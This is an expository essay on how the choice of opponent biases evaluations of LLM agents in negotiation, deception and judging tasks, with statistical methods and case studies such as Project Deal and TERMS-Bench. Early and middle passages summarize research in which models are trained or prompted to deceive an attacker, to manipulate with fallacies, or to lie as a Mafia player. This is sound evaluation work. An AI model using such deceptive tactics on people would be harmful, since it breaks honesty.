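*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studied a conversation in which one model, the attacker, tries to extract private information, such as which team an employee works in, and another, the defender, tries to mislead it. The attacker may already know part of the answer, such as the employee's division, so it can catch a careless lie. The defender succeeds if the attacker ends the conversation convinced of a false answer.

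The four attackers all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, with different prompts. The cross-examiner asks the same question from several angles. The deception-aware attacker has hints about the defender's likely tactics. The bluffing attacker has the same hints and also claims to have information it lacks. The table shows each defender's success rate, in percent, when the attacker had some prior knowledge. All the defenders except the first run on the small Qwen3-14B, and the last three trained against the standard attacker.

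| Defender | Standard | Cross-examiner | Deception-aware | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted to model the attacker's beliefs | 34.4 | 35.4 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, same prompt | 13.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Prompted simply to mislead | 4.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Trained to fool the attacker | 34.4 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 45.8 |
| Trained to infer what the attacker knows | 40.6 | 35.4 | 29.2 | 39.6 |
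| Trained on both | 42.4 | 31.2 | 40.6 | 34.4 |

On average, the three new attackers weren't much harder to fool than the standard one, although Xiao and colleagues describe them as stronger. The mean success rate over the six defenders is 28% against the standard attacker and between 26% and 28% against the others. The mean barely changes because individual defenders' gains and losses cancel out. Gemini 3 Pro drops from 34% to 21% against the bluffing attacker, while the defender trained only to fool rises from 34% to 46%.

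The ranking of the three trained defenders also changes with the attacker, but that may be mostly chance. Many of these rates come from about 100 conversations, so their standard error is about 5 percentage points.

The comparison between the two untrained models with the same prompt is more reliable, especially when it includes the conversations in which the attacker knew nothing beforehand. Over all conversations, Gemini 3 Pro, the much more capable model, succeeded 57.8% of the time against the standard attacker, 22 points more than Qwen3-14B's 36.0%. Against the bluffing attacker, Gemini succeeded 28.0% of the time and Qwen 34.0%. Qwen's 6-point lead could be due to chance, but the loss of Gemini's 22-point lead is too large for that. The researchers changed only the attacker's prompt, not the attacking model.

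Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, studied the opposite problem, how well a model resists manipulation. They had AI agents argue for false answers to factual questions, using one of ten logical fallacies in each argument. A tested model first had to answer the question correctly and reject the false claim on its own. The researchers then showed it up to three of these arguments and checked whether it switched to the false answer.

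The arguments were written in advance, so this attacker doesn't adapt the way a negotiator does. But the study shows how much the results depend on the kind of attack. The table gives the percentage of questions, from one set of 488, on which each model resisted the attack. Equivocation means using a word in two different senses, and an appeal to authority cites an expert or institution in place of evidence.

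| Tested model | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 21.7 | 42.2 | 57.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 71.5 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.3 | 46.3 | 81.1 | 89.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.9 | 36.9 | 22.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 39.2 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.2 | 86.5 | 74.0 | 96.7 | 90.4 |

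GPT-4 and the largest Llama model are almost equal on average, but GPT-4 is 46 points better at resisting equivocation, and Llama is 42 points better at resisting appeals to authority. A test with only one of these attacks would put one model ahead by more than 40 points, and the choice of attack would determine which one.

The effect of model size also depends on the opponent's tactic. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, resistance to appeals to authority rises by 39 points, but resistance to equivocation rises by only 4. Shen and colleagues conclude that resistance improves with scale. This is true of the averages, but a researcher who tested only equivocation could easily have missed the improvement.

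These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern also isn't universal: DeepSeek-V3 had the best score against nine of the ten fallacies, so testing against a single fallacy would usually still have identified the best model.

### Which tasks depend most on the opponent?

Four of these studies tested every model against every opponent. The table splits the variation in their results into the effect of the model, the effect of the opponent, and the interaction between them, which here also includes chance.

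| Task | Tested side | Opponents | Due to tested side | Due to opponent | Interaction and luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling over a price | 5 sellers | 5 buyers | 60% | 39% | 1.5% |
| Supply contracts | 3 buyers | 3 sellers | 32% | 67% | 1% |
| Misleading an attacker | 6 defenders | 4 attackers | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| Resisting fallacies | 6 models | 10 kinds of argument | 47% | 30% | 23% |

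The opponent's average difficulty cancels out of comparisons between models, so the effect of fixing the opponent depends on the size of the last column relative to the part due to the tested side. In both bargaining tasks the last column is tiny. If a researcher tested the sellers against one randomly chosen buyer from the haggling tournament, the earlier formula for a single partner implies that about 97% of the variance in the sellers' scores would reflect average ability. For a randomly chosen fallacy, the figure is about 64%.

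The 10% figure for misleading an attacker makes that task look safer than it is, because one very weak defender and one fairly weak one account for most of the differences between defenders. Without those two, as is usual when researchers compare good models with one another, the interaction and luck together account for 57% of the remaining variation, and the defenders' average ability accounts for only 36%. At these sample sizes, luck could make up more than half of that 57%.

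Hide-and-seek isn't in the table because the published scores don't cover the same models against the same opponents. But the trained model's drop from +38 to −9 as seeker suggests that the opponent matters a great deal in this task too.

The difference probably depends on whether the same behavior works against every opponent. In the haggling tournament, o3's selling style worked best against all five buyers. In hide-and-seek, a habit that beats one opponent gives another something to exploit. A defender's lie may satisfy an attacker who asks simple questions but not one who bluffs. Mistakes in bargaining also seem to depend on the opponent, because a model can have a weakness that shows only when an opponent pushes hard enough.

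The reassuring bargaining results in those two tables involved only reasonably competent opponents. None was as error-prone as GPT-4o-mini, which lost money or let its copy lose money in more than a third of its supply contracts. If some tested models are much better than others at drawing out such errors, a very weak baseline could produce larger interactions than any opponent in these tables.

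## What can random pairings confirm, and what can they miss?

A researcher who has tested every model against one weak baseline can check how much that choice mattered by running a second set of games with randomly chosen opponents. The researcher then estimates the effect of capability from these games and compares it with the original estimate.

### Running the check

Before running any games, the researcher must write down which models can serve as opponents, with which instructions, and how often each should appear. The check estimates an average over this pool, so dropping an awkward opponent afterwards would change the quantity being estimated.

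A random number generator then draws the opponent for each game, with the same probabilities for every tested model. Matching players of similar strength, as gaming sites often do, would ruin this check because strong models would meet strong opponents, and their payoffs would fall for that reason alone.

Roles need balancing as well. In *TERMS-Bench*, Erica Zhang and colleagues have each model play 100 negotiations in each of 18 conditions, with 25 for every combination of role and opening speaker. Every tested model also gets the same price limits, hidden traits and random numbers, so none of them draws easier scenarios. The opponent is a fixed program, but the same balancing works when opponents vary. *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game in which each player controls a different species, instead assigns models to species at random, so that a model's rating doesn't depend on always having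 a good one.

The last step is to compare A's average payoff minus B's in the random games with the same difference in games against the baseline. Only the baseline result includes the interaction difference from the additive model, $g_{A0} - g_{B0}$, so the gap between the two results estimates the bias.

### A regression on both sides' capability

With many tested models, the researcher can use all the random games at once. Take the games in which the tested model sells, and let $Y$ be its percentage of the surplus. Then fit

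$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 C_{\text{own}} + \beta_2 C_{\text{opp}} + \beta_3\, C_{\text{own}} C_{\text{opp}} + \varepsilon$$

where each $C$ is a model's Elo rating, from some outside source such as Arena, in hundreds of points above or below the pool's average.

- $\alpha$ is the expected share of an average seller against an average buyer.
- $\beta_1$ is how much the seller gains from 100 extra points of its own rating, against an average buyer.
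- $\beta_2$ is how much the seller's share changes when an average seller meets a buyer rated 100 points higher. It should normally be negative.
- $\beta_3$ is how much the value of the seller's own capability changes with each 100 points of the buyer's rating.

The product term, $\beta_3$, tests whether the advantage depends on the opponent. Against a buyer with rating $C_{\text{opp}}$, each extra 100 points of the seller's rating is worth $\beta_1 + \beta_3 C_{\text{opp}}$, so if $\beta_3$ is zero, the slope is the same against weak and strong buyers. Suppose instead that $\beta_1$ is 5 and $\beta_3$ is −1.5. Then 100 points of rating are worth 5 + 3 = 8 points of surplus against a buyer 200 points below average, but only 2 against a buyer 200 points above average. A researcher who used only the weak buyer as a baseline would report a slope of 8, when the average over the pool is 5. Baseline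 Q produced the same error in the earlier example.

The purchases need a separate regression, because averaging each model's share over both roles would force the product term to be zero. When every negotiation ends in a deal, the two sides' shares add up to 100%, so exchanging the two models' ratings has to turn a share of 60% into 40%. The product of the two ratings is the same after the exchange, so it can't contribute to that change.

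Averaging over the buyer and seller roles would hide the opponent's effect on GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5-mini in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Switching to the weaker opponent raised GPT-5.2's lead as a buyer by 7.7 points and lowered its lead as a seller by the same amount. The average lead is 8.55 points against both opponents, and it has to be the same because the buyer's and seller's payoffs add up to a constant. If failed deals count as zero, the payoffs no longer do so, and the averages can differ. Separate regressions for each role also allow for the finding by Zhu and colleagues that capability matters more to sellers than to buyers.

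Three thousand games among 30 models provide far fewer than 3,000 independent pieces of evidence about capability, because a model's quirks affect every game it plays. The regression should therefore include a random effect for each tested model and each opponent. Leaving these out would be the fallacy Clark described, and would make the standard errors much too small.

Even a correctly fitted product term detects only a steady trend. Joie Zhang and colleagues found that at high levels of competition, payoffs stopped moving steadily in one direction as capability rose. A straight line fitted to payoffs that rise and then fall could be nearly flat, so analyzing their games would require a curved term or separate estimates for each level of competition. Ratings also leave out bargaining style. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that a developer's typical way of dividing the surplus can override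 a model's capability, so two models with equal ratings may get very different results against the same opponent.

Some models play differently depending on the opponent. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) had five language models play a competitive game in which they could ask the system for a random move. Strong models played predictably against weaker ones to exploit the weaker models' habits, but moved toward equilibrium play against their peers. If equilibrium play roughly breaks even, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, two strong models could differ in how much they win from a weak opponent and still tie with every strong one. Splitting the results of randomly paired games by the opponent's strength would reveal this difference, so the researcher should record who played whom.

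### The cost in precision

Random opponents add another source of luck, because one model may happen to draw easier ones. In an invented example, each model plays 100 games, and payoffs vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard deviation is 8 points for the opponents' main effects and 6 points for the interactions.

Against one fixed opponent, the opponent's main effect cancels, and the standard error of the contrast between two models is

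$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 20^2}{100}} = 2.8$$

With a new random opponent in every game, the opponents' effects and the interactions count as luck too, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times (20^2 + 8^2 + 6^2)}{100}} = 3.2$$

So random pairing costs only 0.4 points of precision, because the luck of the individual game is much larger than the differences between opponents.

The 2.8 also excludes a larger error, the interaction difference $g_{A0} - g_{B0}$ in the contrast between models A and B against the fixed opponent. This difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 6^2} = 8.5$ points, and playing more games against the same opponent doesn't reduce it. The table shows each design's typical error in estimating the true contrast over a large pool.

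| Opponents | 100 games per model | 1,000 games per model |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 8.9 points | 8.5 points |
| Five, drawn at random for each game | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| A new one in every game | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |

The researcher can recover most of the lost precision by using one random list of 100 opponents for both models. The opponents' main effects then cancel again, and the standard error falls from 3.2 to just under 3.0.

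The middle row is closer to what most researchers can manage, since few have access to 100 different competent models. With five opponents, the interactions are averaged over only five draws, however many games the models play. Playing ten times as many games reduces the typical miss by just one point, and no number of games can bring it below 3.8. If the conclusion is only about those five opponents, it doesn't have to generalize to others, so the typical miss is about 3 points with 100 games and shrinks toward zero with more.

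Evaluators can enlarge a pool by giving the same model different instructions, but they have to test whether this creates different opponents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, changing the stated cost of delay changed the split a great deal. But in Project Deal, Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their owners' higher asking prices. Twenty differently instructed versions of one model might therefore add little to a pool.

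### How many opponents are enough?

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* gives a formula for the smallest difference that a study of this kind can reliably detect. Suppose models A and B both play the same $M$ opponents, with $K$ games against each. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, it must be at least

$$\delta = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{M}}$$

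Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances due to luck when each model replays the same opponent, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of A's lead over B across opponents. $K$ divides only $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$, so the researcher has to add opponents to reduce the contribution of $\omega^2$.

In the invented example, $\omega^2$ is 72 (the square of 8.5). With five opponents and 20 games against each, the smallest detectable difference is 13.3 points. With unlimited games against the same five, it is still 10.6 points. In the three-opponent example, B was 3 points better than A over the pool. Detecting a lead of that size would take at least 63 opponents, even with unlimited games against each.

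The study applied the formula to ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Every pair of models played each of five classic games 300 times, so any two models had eight opponents in common. The share of the 45 comparisons between models that showed a detectable difference rose with the number of matches per opponent, but leveled off at about 150 matches. The formula predicts this once luck is small compared with $\omega^2$. In some games, the comparisons never reached significance, even with all 300 matches. Question-and-answer benchmarks, by contrast, give much more stable results after about five repetitions.

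The number of matches needed also depended on the game. The study measured how often a smaller sample put two models in the same order as the full 300 matches did. In Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, 20 matches were enough for 95% agreement. Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among several battlefields, needed 200. Cournot Duopoly was the noisiest of the five games, but its differences between models were larger still. Agreement measures only whether a ranking repeats against the same opponents, and a ranking that repeats perfectly could still be wrong for a different pool.

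The study warns against comparing scores from its different experiments, since each score depends on the opponents in that experiment. The effect can be large. Besides single models, the researchers tested selectors, programs that choose which of the ten models plays each round. One selector, the Thompson sampler, increasingly picks whichever model has done well so far. In Cournot Duopoly, it scored 39.4 out of 100 against single models and 47.1 against other selectors, while another selector, the Causal LLM Router, fell from 27.1 to 19.7. Changing the opponents therefore more than doubled the Thompson sampler's lead, from 12 points to 27. Both experiments averaged over several opponents, so averaging alone doesn't make the difference between two scores independent of the opponent pool.

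### When agreement means little

Suppose the check finds no significant difference between the random and the fixed-opponent estimates. That is reassuring only if the check could have found one. In the invented example, with 100 games per model in each design, the difference between the two contrasts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2.8^2 + 3.2^2} \approx 4.2$$

A bias of typical size, 8.5 points, is only twice the standard error, so a significance test would miss it about half the time. If the researcher plays just 20 random games per model, the test would miss it about 80% of the time. With 400 games per model in each design, the test would catch it 98% of the time. The researcher should therefore report a confidence interval for the discrepancy, because an estimate of zero, plus or minus 8 points, shows that the check hasn't ruled out much.

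Checks with few games are common because games among strong models are expensive. The randomized tournament in *SidConArena* had 20 games. Even if a model played in all 20 and finished ahead of a given rival in half of them, the 95% margin of error on that 50% rate would be about 22 percentage points either way.

A trend across many models is easier to check than a single contrast, but it still takes a lot of games. Suppose 30 models have ratings with a standard deviation of 100 points, and the baseline exaggerates the slope by 3 points of surplus per 100 points of rating, as baseline Q did. With the same noise and interactions as before, and 100 games per model in each design, the check would detect the exaggeration about 70% of the time. The abstracts of the conference and Princeton thesis versions of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* don't mention a random-pairing check. One would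 be useful for the finding about surplus extraction, because a weakness shared by the opponents could distort the size of the effect.

A fixed-opponent estimate and a random-pairing estimate can also agree even when the results vary widely between opponents. In the earlier three-opponent example, A's lead over B ranged from +8 points to −13. A researcher who used the middle opponent as the baseline would find a lead of −4 with the fixed opponent and −3 with random pairings, and might conclude that the opponent hardly matters, even though the choice between A and B depends on whom they will face. Any report of a random-pairing check should therefore include the spread of the leads, $\omega^2$. An average over a pool can't replace a test of the expected pairing, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* advises firms to simulate the specific pairing of vendors they expect before they hand negotiations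 to an agent.

A pool may also contain less variety than its model names suggest. In Colonel Blotto, all ten models in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* spread their budgets almost evenly across the battlefields. Drawing opponents at random from those ten would amount to using the same opponent every time. The results would agree closely with those against any one of them, but researchers would not learn how the tested model handles an opponent that concentrates its forces. Developer names are also an unreliable guide to variety. In the Chicken Game, where each player either dares or swerves, Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, but the smaller and larger versions of the same model never did. Researchers can instead record how candidates behave in pilot games, such as how high their opening offers are and how fast they concede, and choose a pool that covers the range of behavior.

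Finally, some errors affect both designs equally. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), which repeats an earlier negotiation benchmark with more models, lists leakage (test material in a model's training data) and inconsistent metrics among the problems that can make comparisons between models unfair. If A has seen the game's scenarios and B hasn't, A will do better against both the baseline and random opponents. The same is true if the shared instructions suit A, or if the scoring program misreads B's offers.

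Randomizing the opponent also doesn't randomize capability, which still varies with a model's size, training and style. Random pairings can show that a contrast holds across opponents, but explaining the contrast requires other evidence.

### Project Deal

Project Deal, Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings, assigned models at random and let the agents choose their partners. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 participants from its San Francisco office $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Their answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack with no human involvement.

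Claude Opus 4.5 represented every employee in two of the four markets. In the other two, each employee was randomly assigned either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. The employees learned which market was real and how the markets differed only after completing a survey about the results.

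Because the models were assigned at random, Opus users and Haiku users should have had similar belongings and similar demands on average. Anthropic compared the same people across the two mixed markets and estimated that Opus users completed 2.07 more deals (p = 0.001). An item was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

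The price effects mentioned earlier come from a regression on all 782 sales in the four markets:

$$\text{price} = \text{item} + \text{market} + 2.68\,S - 2.45\,B + \varepsilon$$

$S$ is 1 if an Opus agent sells and 0 if a Haiku agent does, and $B$ is the same for the buyer. The item term allows for the fact that a snowboard costs more than ping-pong balls, and the market term for differences between the four runs. The seller effect has a p-value of 0.030 and the buyer effect one of 0.015. For a given item, these are the implied prices relative to a sale between two Haiku agents:

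| | Haiku buys | Opus buys |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus sells | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

This regression has no product term, so it assumes that an Opus seller gains the same $2.68 over a Haiku seller whichever model is buying. The average prices by pair suggest this may not hold. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The difference of $5.55 is more than twice the $2.45 that the regression implies.

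Opus may be especially good at selling to a weaker buyer, an interaction that a weak baseline would exaggerate. But these averages don't adjust for which items were sold, and a few expensive items sold to Haiku could explain the difference. Adding $S \times B$ to the regression could distinguish the two explanations, but the market was probably too small for that. The published p-values imply standard errors of $1.00 to $1.25 for the two effects, and an interaction usually has about twice the standard error of a main effect. The unexplained $3.10 would then be well within the range of chance.

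In Project Deal, the price effects for buyers and sellers are nearly equal, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that capability matters more to sellers. But the standard errors are more than a dollar, so Project Deal can't rule out a moderate difference between the roles.

The larger problem is that the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic is concerned that this may make the estimates too high, but it could also make them too low, because there is a price only when two agents agree to trade. If Opus accepted low prices to close difficult sales that Haiku would not have closed at all, those sales would lower Opus's average price and make it look like a worse bargainer.

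The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows how hard it is to separate bargaining from the rest of the market. An Opus agent asked $60 for it, several buyers bid against one another, and it sold for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35. The Opus agent earned the owner $30 more, but much of that came from the higher asking price and competition between buyers. A two-agent evaluation would leave out the competition.

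The estimate of 2.07 extra deals avoids this problem because it includes everyone, even people whose agents sold nothing. But part of Opus's lead may consist of deals taken from Haiku users, since once an Opus agent has bought a bike, no Haiku agent can buy it. If everyone upgraded to Opus, they couldn't all gain two deals by taking them from one another.

Random pairing in the market would have assigned each seller a buyer and had the two negotiate over something the buyer wanted. This would isolate bargaining skill but remove the search for partners that makes a market realistic.

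The participants' judgments would have been a poor substitute for the price data. They rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345).

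In *Project Swap* (September 2026), Anthropic's more controlled sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices each offered a book, and their agents traded on open floors. Anthropic re-ran every floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that an agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. So many repetitions with the same people and books remove much of the luck that remained in Project Deal, where Anthropic ran the mixed market only twice. But agents on an open floor still choose whom to deal with. The agents were also all versions of Claude, so neither experiment shows how large the advantage would be against another developer's agent.

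## Which designs do without a single baseline?

Researchers can draw opponents at random to keep a result from depending on a single baseline. They also use panels of baselines, full tournaments, programmed counterparts, opponents that developers never see in advance, and opponents fitted to one model's weaknesses. These designs estimate different quantities, so two of them can rank the same models differently and both be correct.

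### A panel of baselines

The smallest change is to repeat the whole test with several baselines. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, did this with Mini-Mafia, a cut-down version of the party game Mafia. One of four players dies before the discussion starts, leaving a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who doesn't know either of their roles. The three talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The town wins if the mafioso is arrested, which mostly depends on whom the villager believes.

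Costa and Vicente measured a model in one role by giving both of the other roles to a single background model. They tested ten models in each role with five different background models, playing 100 games per combination. The background model serves as a baseline opponent, although with three players this isn't strictly a bilateral evaluation. The table shows how many games six of the ten models, all now old, won as the villager.

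| Villager | With DeepSeek V3.1 | With GPT-4.1 Mini | With GPT-5 Mini | With Grok 3 Mini | With Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 76 | 82 | 98 | 92 | 70 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62 | 82 | 93 | 78 | 43 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70 | 73 | 87 | 75 | 52 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 58 | 60 | 71 | 65 | 59 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 63 | 69 | 68 | 46 | 59.0 |
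| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 54 | 70 | 44 | 42 | 54.4 |

Grok 3 Mini ranks first with every background model, although it ties with Claude Opus 4.1 when the background model is GPT-4.1 Mini. The order of the other models changes with the background model. For example, Opus ranks second of the ten models with GPT-5 Mini and ninth with Mistral 7B.

That drop probably means little. With the Mistral background, the nine models other than Grok 3 Mini won between 42 and 59 games, which is about the spread that luck would produce if all nine were equally good. Their order with that background is therefore close to random.

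Costa and Vicente's own model of the game explains why this can happen. They give each language model three numbers: $m$ for how well it deceives as the mafioso, $d$ for how well it makes its case as the detective, and $v$ for how strongly it responds, as the villager, to the difference between the two. If $p$ is the probability that the mafia wins, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

When the mafioso and the detective are equally convincing, $m-d$ is zero and $p$ is 50% for any $v$, so a better villager wins no more often than a worse one. If $d$ is 1 higher than $m$, a villager with $v=1$ wins 73% of its games and one with $v=2$ wins 88%. With the Mistral background, the ten villagers together won 50.1% of their games, almost exactly what the formula gives for an even match.

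The formula uses 30 numbers to predict results for all 1,000 ways of assigning ten models to three roles. Costa and Vicente fitted it to 14,000 games in 140 of those combinations. On combinations left out of the fitting, its squared error was 76.6% lower than that of a constant prediction of 50%. That prediction is easy to beat, since the mafia won only about 35% of games overall and a constant prediction of 35% would also have had a lower error.

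Luck doesn't explain all the changes in order. In the full table of ten villagers and five backgrounds, the variance left after accounting for both sides' averages is about twice what luck alone would produce. The excess implies interaction effects with a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with about 9 for the models' average ability. By the earlier formula for a single partner, average ability would account for about 79% of the variance in lasting differences between models tested with one randomly chosen background. Averaging over five backgrounds divides the interaction variance by five and raises that share to about 95%.

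As a check on their first analysis, Costa and Vicente also combined the backgrounds by averaging z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a model scores above or below the average of all ten models with that background. Averaging z-scores stops a background with widely spread scores from dominating, but it also gives a background that mostly measures luck as much weight as an informative one. Opus's second place with GPT-5 Mini (a z-score of +1.5) is well supported, while its ninth place with Mistral (−0.9) is nearly meaningless, yet the Mistral score cancels more than half of the GPT-5 Mini score. Weighting each background by how reliably it separates the models would avoid this.

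A panel of five opponents requires five times as many games as a single baseline if each pairing plays the same number. A researcher with a fixed budget can instead play a fifth as many games against each opponent, which usually still gives a better estimate of average ability. The result also depends on the instructions. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with one of 12 words, the models' new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.5.

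### A round robin with one rating per model

In a round robin, every tested model also serves as a baseline for all the others. If every pairing plays the same number of games, the researcher can simply average each model's results, as in the haggling tournament by Bergemann and colleagues. If some pairings are missing or have more games than others, simple averages would reward models that met easy opponents. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by estimating a strength $\beta$ for each model such that

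$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Multiplying them by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, turns them into Elo ratings.

In an invented example, three models play 100 games per pairing. A wins 60 against B, B wins 70 against C, and A wins 60 against C. A single strength score per model would not show that A beats B but wins fewer games than B does against C.

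| Pairing | Observed | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 53% |
| B against C | 70% | 63% |
| A against C | 60% | 67% |

A beats both B and C, and B beats C, so there is no cycle. Given A's margin over B and B's over C, A should beat C 78% of the time, but it wins only 60%. The fitted strengths are a compromise whose predictions are off by about 7 points for every pairing. A user choosing a model to face C would pick A from the ratings, although B beats C more often. The error arises because the Bradley–Terry model has no term for interactions.

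Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a round robin with a fixed baseline for ranking models. They used 20 models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model picks the better of two answers. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which is also the benchmark's usual reference model. They ranked the models 20 times, each time with a different one of the 20 as the only reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Between any two rankings, 61% kept their place on average.

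This is a strict measure, because a swap between two nearly equal neighbors changes both their places. The instability did not come from cycles in the overall results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Xu and colleagues found no such cycle over the whole set of instructions when each pair of answers was judged in both orders, twice in each order. When they used a single judgment in a random order, one appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

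Inconsistent verdicts were more common on single instructions, occurring on 4% of them for three models of clearly different quality and on 8.5% for three similar models. These inconsistencies mostly averaged out across instructions, but the sizes of the wins were still inconsistent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, but it won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68% of its own comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The two GPT-4 models are therefore equal if GPT-4o is the baseline and 4 points apart if Claude 3 Opus is.

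Xu and colleagues then fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to the full round robin and compared the resulting ranking with the one from human votes on Arena (then called Chatbot Arena). The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 96.4%, up from 95.0% with the usual single reference. Both figures are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

They also report Kendall's correlation, which makes the improvement easier to picture. It depends on how many of the 190 pairs among the 20 models the two rankings put in opposite orders.

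| Method | Pairs in a different order from Arena |
|---|---|
| Single reference, no length correction | 35 |
| Round robin, no length correction | 30 |
| Single reference, with length correction | 17 |
| Round robin, with length correction | 13 |

For judged answers, a known bias in the scoring mattered more than the choice of reference. The round robin put four or five more pairs of models in the same order as the human voters, while correcting for length did so for about 18 more. With 20 models, a gain of four pairs is only modest evidence that the round robin would do better on a new set.

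The reference in this study is a finished text, not an opponent that reacts, so we can't use the 20% and 61% figures to judge how stable a negotiation ranking would be. A round robin also takes more work in a negotiation, because all 435 pairings among 30 models need new games. With instructions, each model writes its answers once, and a round robin only adds judgments.

Bradley–Terry strengths also suit games with a winner. Counting the larger share of the surplus as a win would treat a seller that gets 51% the same as one that gets 90%. The additive model from earlier keeps that difference, and researchers can fit it to an incomplete round robin in the same way.

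A final problem is that the tested models are also the opponents. If a developer enters five nearly identical versions of one model, any weakness they share counts five times in every other model's results.

### Adding a model without replaying everything

Xu and colleagues also propose a method for adding models to an existing ranking with less computation, called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM. It resembles a Swiss-system chess tournament, in which players face opponents with similar scores.

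1. The new model meets a randomly chosen model from the ranking.
2. The program re-estimates all the Bradley–Terry strengths, including the new model's.
3. The new model meets whichever remaining model has the strength closest to its own current estimate.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until the new model has met about $\log_2 M$ opponents, where $M$ is the number of models already in the ranking.

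The number of comparisons grows logarithmically because SWIM places each new model by binary search. Each comparison shows roughly whether the model belongs above or below a certain point in the ranking, so doubling the ranking's length adds only one comparison. A 31st model would need five opponents instead of 30, and a model joining a ranking of 1,000 would need ten. In tests with samples of the 20 models, SWIM's rankings agreed with the Arena ranking almost as well as the full round robin's did.

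SWIM saves money by choosing opponents of similar strength, which are the most informative ones for placing a model. Strong models therefore meet stronger opponents than weak models do, so only the fitted ratings are comparable across models, not the raw payoffs. Because a strong new model mostly meets strong opponents, SWIM games also give little evidence about how much it would extract from a weak one. With only five opponents, the new model's rating depends more on how it interacts with those particular opponents than it would after a full round robin.

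### A programmed counterpart

A single program plays the other side in *TERMS-Bench*, the set of 1,800 identical negotiations, but the researchers can deliberately vary its behavior.

Most of the program's bargaining comes down to one rule. In each round it moves some fraction $\lambda$ of the way from its last offer toward its hidden price limit. A seller with a limit of $40 that last asked for $58 would, with $\lambda = 0.2$, ask for

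$$58 - 0.2 \times (58 - 40) = \$54.40$$

plus or minus a small random amount. The fraction is larger if the program is in a hurry or has a conciliatory stance, and smaller if it is aggressive. It can also shrink when the tested model has just made a large concession, so that a generous opponent gets less in return.

Erica Zhang and colleagues created six versions of this program, which differ in known ways. Four cover the combinations of two properties: whether the program responds mainly to its own hidden situation or to the tested model's recent behavior, and whether the tone of its messages reveals its stance. The other two are an erratic bargainer and a hostile one. Each model meets all six in three kinds of scenario: ordinary ones, ones that put the program under time pressure, and ones in which no deal is possible.

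The table shows some of the results where a deal was possible. The last column compares each model's gains with those of the best possible play against the program.

| Negotiator | Deals closed | Share of surplus, failed deals as zero | Percentage of best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
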